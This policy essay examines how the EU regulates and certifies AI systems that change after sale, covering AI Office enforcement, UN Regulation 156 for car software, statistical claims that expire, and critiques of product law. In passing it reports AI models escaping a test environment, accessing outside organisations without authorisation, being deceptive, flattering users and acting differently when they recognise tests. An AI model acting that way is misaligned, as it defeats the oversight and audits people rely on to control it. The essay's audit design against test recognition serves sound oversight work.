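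Its powers began shortly after a serious incident. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI may have been within the limit when it published the post.

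According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 providers were involved. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two sets of questions, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The second set went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training content.

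On 11 September a Commission spokesperson told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

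Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that many of the Act's duties concern models on the market, whereas a company may be testing a model it has not released. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin long before release, which supports the case that the Act applies, though less strongly for a model that the company never puts on sale.

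A request for information is a mild measure, but it is stronger than the compliance talks on which the AI Office had mainly relied, because a company that gives misleading answers risks a fine. Officials still have to check the answers, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each provider that received a request, and some of these providers have several models.

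### Four models in seven weeks

Developers now release models much faster than product assessors usually work. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis described Gemini 4 Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, Google would release more than 20 further models in the 13 to 18 months that a medical device certificate typically took. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because medical certification includes time in a queue and some of Google's models may differ little from each other. But even the Code's period of 20 business days for an outside evaluation is longer than the average gap between these releases. Evaluators would have to test several models at once, start well before release, or skip models that qualify as similar.

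Even longer testing can give an unreliable result. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested. This makes good behaviour in an announced test weaker evidence of how a model behaves in use.

Companies can stop a release faster than any assessor. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users authorised. OpenAI had released the April 2025 update despite testers' doubts about the model's behaviour, so the decision to shelve Astra suggests that the company's promise to let such problems block a launch had some effect.

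OpenAI gave up a planned product when it made this decision, so the decision is better evidence than a written policy. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as a failure. The Code would have required it to send the AI Office a model report only if it had gone ahead with the release. Regulators therefore see models that pass a company's tests more easily than models that fail, although they would learn more from the failed models about what the company considers a failure.

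## Proposals for certifying systems that keep changing

European legislators spent much of 2026 arguing about which law should cover AI in products. The choice affects how updates are regulated, because each product law has its own rule on changes. Other proposals would alter what assessors certify, how long a certificate lasts or who supervises the assessors. Some legal scholars doubt that product law suits AI at all.

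### Leaving medical AI to device law

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a position that would have moved medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as legislators later did with machinery. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems would then have applied to manufacturers through the rules on medical devices and laboratory tests. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (Olbrechts, 2026) defends this move on behalf of MedTech Europe, the industry's association. In one example, a company whose software helps detect cancer in tissue samples must already prove that the software works clinically, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. Olbrechts argues that a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat this work without adding a meaningful check.

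There is less duplication than claimed, because one notified body already checks the device against both laws in a single procedure. The argument is stronger for updates, because a retrained version is subject to a different test under each law and the company has to document both. With a single test, the assessor could also judge a new kind of error in its clinical setting, for example by asking whether a pathologist would notice it.

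Olbrechts concedes the main objection, that neither law might clearly apply until the new requirements and standards exist. The same objection applies to the transfer of machinery. To address it, Olbrechts suggests writing the requirements directly into the device rules, with fixed dates. Cars and aircraft have been in Section B since the AI Act became law, but they are an imperfect precedent because public authorities approve them, whereas private notified bodies assess medical devices. Olbrechts accepts that not all notified bodies have the necessary AI specialists.

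The Council of the EU wanted devices to stay under both laws, and its position prevailed in the agreement of 7 May 2026. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. The Council gave its final approval in late June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments as a whole more cosmetic than real because they postponed excessive demands on high-risk systems without removing them.

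The industry then turned to the reform of the device rules. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 already included the transfer to Section B, although its proposal on the AI Act a month earlier had left devices in Section A. Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. In July, the TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* had criticised the plan to abolish most unannounced audits. Its members sell such audits and would lose business, but concern about the two changes together is fair, because the transfer would leave AI updates to device law alone just as the same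 reform reduces routine checks. Parliament must still agree the text with the Council, which refused the transfer in May.

### Certifying the update process, as for cars

Carmakers already work under a rule written for products that change after sale. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

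An approval authority, or a testing organisation working for it, first audits the carmaker's software update management system. The carmaker must show that it can:

- identify the software versions on its vehicles
- find out which other systems depend on the one it is changing
- determine whether an update affects anything that an authority has approved
- protect updates from tampering

The resulting certificate is valid for at most three years. A carmaker without one cannot get a new vehicle type approved under the regulation.

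The regulation also ties software to approvals through an identifier called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of a technical regulation. Steering software, which falls under Regulation 79, would have an R79SWIN. If a carmaker corrects a spelling mistake on the navigation screen, the identifier stays the same because the update affects no approved characteristic. But if the carmaker changes how sharply the car can steer by itself, it must notify the authority, which may ask for new tests before it extends the approval. The software then gets a new identifier. An inspector can read the identifier through a standard connection in the car and look up the matching approval.

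This would have helped the hospital with four linked AI systems. The risk score's provider would have had to look for systems that depend on the score, and the ward alarm could have checked the identifier and warned staff when it changed. But the hospital's systems came from four companies, whereas a carmaker controls nearly everything in its vehicle, so somebody would have to search for dependencies across all four companies' products.

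Under the European system, manufacturers have been able to make major updates to driver-assistance and automated driving software, but only after approval. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot system takes over the driving in certain motorway traffic. In December 2024 the German authority approved a version that works at up to 95 km/h instead of 60, and Mercedes could offer it to existing customers without new hardware. The wait for approval can be long. American customers used Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which still requires a driver's supervision, for years while most European drivers had no access to it.

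American carmakers certify their own vehicles and need no approval before updating them. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them an update meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Four months later the regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had crashed. Regulation 156 might not have prevented this. Under it, authorities check whether a carmaker can control and document an update, but not whether a warning keeps drivers attentive. In Europe, that is covered by separate technical regulations for each function. One of these, Regulation 171 on driver-assistance systems, also requires manufacturers to monitor the systems in use and report to the authority at least once a year.

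It is hard to tell whether Regulation 156 has made updates safer. Authorities do not normally publish their audits, and the rule has covered all new cars for only about two and a half years. Carmakers can also choose which country's authority approves a vehicle for the whole EU, which gives authorities some of the same incentives as notified bodies. Volkswagen cars with software that recognised emissions tests had passed national approval for years before the scandal broke in 2015. The EU later gave the Commission power to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

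The rule works best where the law sets measurable limits for a function, because an engineer can then judge whether an update affects them. An update to a language model could affect any answer, so almost every update would count. OpenAI's release process in April 2025 was orderly but had no test for flattery. A certificate for an AI company's update process should therefore name the tests that every release must pass, as change plans for medical software do.

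### A claim with a confidence level and an expiry date

*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes replacing the lasting certificate with a statistical claim that expires on a stated date. The claim is that, with a stated level of confidence, one exact version of a system fails in less than a given share of cases for a declared mix of uses. If the claim expires or monitoring raises an alarm, whoever uses the system must switch to a declared fallback, such as human review.

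Suppose the provider of the ward alarm claims that fewer than 5% of its decisions are wrong. Independent doctors review 400 decisions. An alarm with an error rate of exactly 5% would make about 20 errors, but it could make fewer by luck. To keep such an alarm's chance of passing below 2.5%, the doctors can accept at most 11 errors. An alarm with a true error rate of 2% would pass 89% of the time.

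The claim identifies the version by a configuration digest, a digital fingerprint computed from the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits. If the provider changes any of these, the fingerprint no longer matches and the claim lapses. A computer can check for a mismatch instantly, whereas under the AI Act lawyers can dispute whether a change was foreseen or affects compliance.

Each new version then needs its own audit, and every audit could pass a bad version by chance. If each audit carries a 2.5% risk, the chance of wrongly passing at least one of eight unacceptable versions is up to 18%. An error budget limits the total. The simplest budget halves the permitted risk at every audit, so that the sum never exceeds 5%. With 400 reviewed decisions each time, the ward alarm would face these limits:

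| Audit | Permitted risk of passing a bad version | Most errors allowed | Chance that a good version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 11 | 89% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 10 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.31% | 8 | 59% |
| 8 | 0.02% | 5 | 19% |

After two years of quarterly updates, the audit would reject four out of five good versions. deVadoss therefore considers a budget that grows again whenever a version passes. In simulations with 24 audits, this let through 92% of good versions, compared with 21% under halving. But the guarantee is weaker. When the bad versions failed exactly at the limit, at least one of them passed in 34% of the simulations, compared with 1% under halving. The regulator would have to choose between avoiding any wrong certificate and keeping the share of wrong certificates low.

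The proposal also deals with systems that recognise tests. The auditor secretly picks a random sample of real cases in advance and publishes an encrypted record of the choice, so that nobody can alter the sample later. The system handles these cases without any sign that they will be audited. A system might fail in 6% of real cases, above the 5% limit, but recognise every ordinary test and make 60% fewer errors there. deVadoss calculates that such a system would pass an ordinary audit 74% of the time and an audit of the secret sample 0.2% of the time. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, and inspectors could adopt it without the rest.

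The digest may be too strict. Correcting one word in a prompt would end the claim, as would any new note an agent saves to its memory. An agent that learns from its users might never keep the same digest for a day. A company that rents its model may also be unable to compute a reliable digest, because it cannot see what the supplier changed. Regulators could exempt some changes, but they would then need a rule on which changes matter, which was already in dispute.

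Protecting small groups requires reviewing many more decisions. If the ward alarm is wrong in 15% of decisions about patients who make up 1% of the total, and in 2% of decisions about all others, an audit of 400 decisions still passes it about 85% of the time. Doctors would need to review about 31,200 decisions to give that group its own guarantee through ordinary random sampling. The basic calculation also gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed haemorrhage.

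All the evidence comes from simulations, none of which included a real AI system. deVadoss points to older certificates that depend on continued compliance, such as an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which stays effective only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules. Under the AI Act, notified bodies' certificates for biometric systems expire, but systems under internal control have no such limit, so deVadoss is only partly right to treat the Act's assessments as having no expiry.

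A claim that expires suits face recognition and other systems whose errors an assessor can count. For a general assistant, somebody would first have to define a failure and describe the mix of uses, and the provider has an incentive to declare a mix of easy ones. deVadoss proposes fining providers according to how far the declared mix differs from real use, but an authority would have to observe real use to measure the difference. On a hospital ward it would need access to patient data, and for a private assistant it might have to read people's conversations.

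### A European agency and the planned Product Act

All of these certificates would still depend on competent assessors. In October 2026 the TÜV-Verband proposed an EU Product Compliance Agency, because countries apply and enforce the same product rules differently. The agency would work on market surveillance, accreditation, the notification of assessors and digital product data (Retail-News, *TÜV fordert EU-Agentur für Produktsicherheit und Compliance*, 2026).

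If one agency handled both accreditation and market surveillance, it could see which assessors had certified the products that later proved dangerous. Today that information is spread over 27 countries. One precedent is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which has certified aircraft designs since 2003 and also inspects national authorities. But it deals with far fewer manufacturers than a general product agency would, and aviation had a long tradition of public certification.

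The TÜV-Verband wants stronger supervision of notified bodies, including those among its own members. This would serve those members' interests, since a strict assessor loses customers to lenient ones abroad. None of the four fields would change who chooses and pays the assessor. To change that, the agency would need something like the random assignment and central payment that researchers tested in Gujarat.

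An agency would also need standards for judging assessors. CEN and CENELEC want accreditation to keep using standards of international origin so that certificates stay comparable worldwide. This is sensible for trade, but the general standard for product certifiers does not define AI expertise. The agency would therefore have to add its own tests of competence, for example by giving every applicant the same faulty system and seeing who finds the fault.

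The European Product Act is the obvious place to create such an agency. In a reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) described it as a package of three revisions, covering the New Legislative Framework, market surveillance and standardisation. The Commission planned to propose it in the third quarter of 2026. On 10 September, Euronews reported on a draft that would also make online marketplaces liable. The TÜV-Verband still called the framework's reform forthcoming on 5 October, and the Commission does not appear to have published a proposal by early December, so there is no official text yet on notified bodies or software updates. However, the Commission's consultation covered assessors, digital product passports and the reuse of products, according to Ashton.

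In that debate, the Environmental Coalition on Standards wants a used product with a CE mark to keep its presumption of conformity, so that assessors can concentrate on the refurbishment. The idea would suit software, since an assessor could accept the old evidence for an AI system and examine only the update. But after retraining, the provider might have to rerun the old tests before anyone could rely on that evidence. The same problem applies to the Blue Guide's permission to reuse test results.

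Consumer groups have concentrated on enforcement. In *Towards the EU Product Act* (2026), BEUC asks for stronger market surveillance because of unsafe goods from online marketplaces outside the EU. It also expects the product passport to carry mandatory information for assessment and market surveillance, and wants common definitions for companies that repair or refurbish goods. For AI, a passport could show the current version and the assessment that covers it, much like a car's software identifier. This would help an inspector find an unassessed version but would not show how well the system works.

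The proposal for a European market surveillance authority has unusually broad support. France has called for one, and the European Parliament has asked the Commission to assess whether one is needed. Orgalim, which represents technology industries, includes it among ten proposals. Ashton reports that both Orgalim and BusinessEurope want its mandate to be limited, because national authorities know their own markets better. Orgalim also suggests that the authority check products for business use, which national inspectors tend to neglect. These would include hospital software and hiring tools.

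Parcels could take up most of the authority's time. According to informal figures cited by Ashton, cheap imports rose to about 5.8 billion consignments in 2025. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports in 2024, down from 203 two years earlier. Software updates don't pass through customs, and it is unclear whether a fee on physical goods would pay for AI specialists. If legislators create the authority, they should give it a separate budget and staff for software, or leave AI to the AI Office and national AI authorities.

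### The case against treating AI as a product

Better assessors would not satisfy critics who think the AI Act is based on the wrong kind of law. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the draft to product safety law from the 1980s. They objected that it would leave value judgements to standards organisations with little experience of fundamental rights, and let most providers assess themselves. A standards committee can agree how to measure the gap between men's and women's chances of being shortlisted for a job, but how large a gap the law should tolerate is a political and legal question, and job applicants have almost no voice in the committee.

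Edwards, in *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022), objected to treating AI as a finished product. An AI system passes between many organizations and has different effects in different places, but the draft EU AI Act put most duties on the provider. For example, a vendor that sells a hiring tool to a retailer cannot know that the retailer will give half the weight to weekend availability, and a mother who misses the shortlist as a result has no contract with either company. Edwards wanted to share duties along the whole supply chain, give rights to the people affected, and require an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before use.

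Almada and Petit argue in *The EU AI Act* (2025) that the methods of product safety and fundamental rights law do not combine easily. An engineer can accept a small remaining risk if the product does enough good overall. A court hearing an applicant's discrimination claim asks whether the employer can justify how it treated that person, and good average outcomes do not justify that treatment. On this view, a certificate can only be a first filter, and individual cases have to be decided under data protection and equality law.

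Legislators adopted some of these ideas. The final Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority and, for many high-risk systems, ask the deployer to explain a decision that significantly affects them. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and update the assessment when relevant facts change. An ordinary retailer that uses a hiring tool does not have to make this assessment, so the case Edwards describes best remains largely outside the rule.

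Courts can apply rights law to a system without a product test. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data to flag possible welfare fraud. The judges found that the law behind it did not sufficiently protect private life, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked. They did not need to measure its error rate or decide which version they were judging. This is an advantage for a system that changes every month, because a ruling on whether the government may use such a system at all still applies after the next update.

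But the case reached judgment more than five years after the legal basis for SyRI took effect, and organisations had to bring it because most people could not know that the system had flagged them. Product law provides technical files, logs, test data, and inspectors who can order a withdrawal without waiting for a victim, all of which those claimants lacked. A rejected job applicant who sues will have a better chance if the vendor has had to record how each version treated men and women. The critics' proposals would therefore work better alongside product law than in place of it.

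Both approaches are harder to apply to open-ended assistants, because an assessor needs a purpose to test against and a court needs a claimant and a decision. A person whom a chatbot gradually persuades to stop taking medicine may never bring a claim. The duties for general-purpose models do not depend on a defined purpose, but they focus on large-scale risks and would catch few such cases.

The dispute over who should set the limits may be easier to settle. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wants a permanent independent body within the Commission to replace the current system of harmonised standards. Ashton says the body's legal and technical experts could check standards against fundamental rights. BusinessEurope defends industry's role in writing standards but wants an early check on new laws, partly to keep legislators from delegating political questions to committees.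 Both organisations could accept an arrangement where legislators set the permissible gap between men and women, and engineers write the test that measures it.
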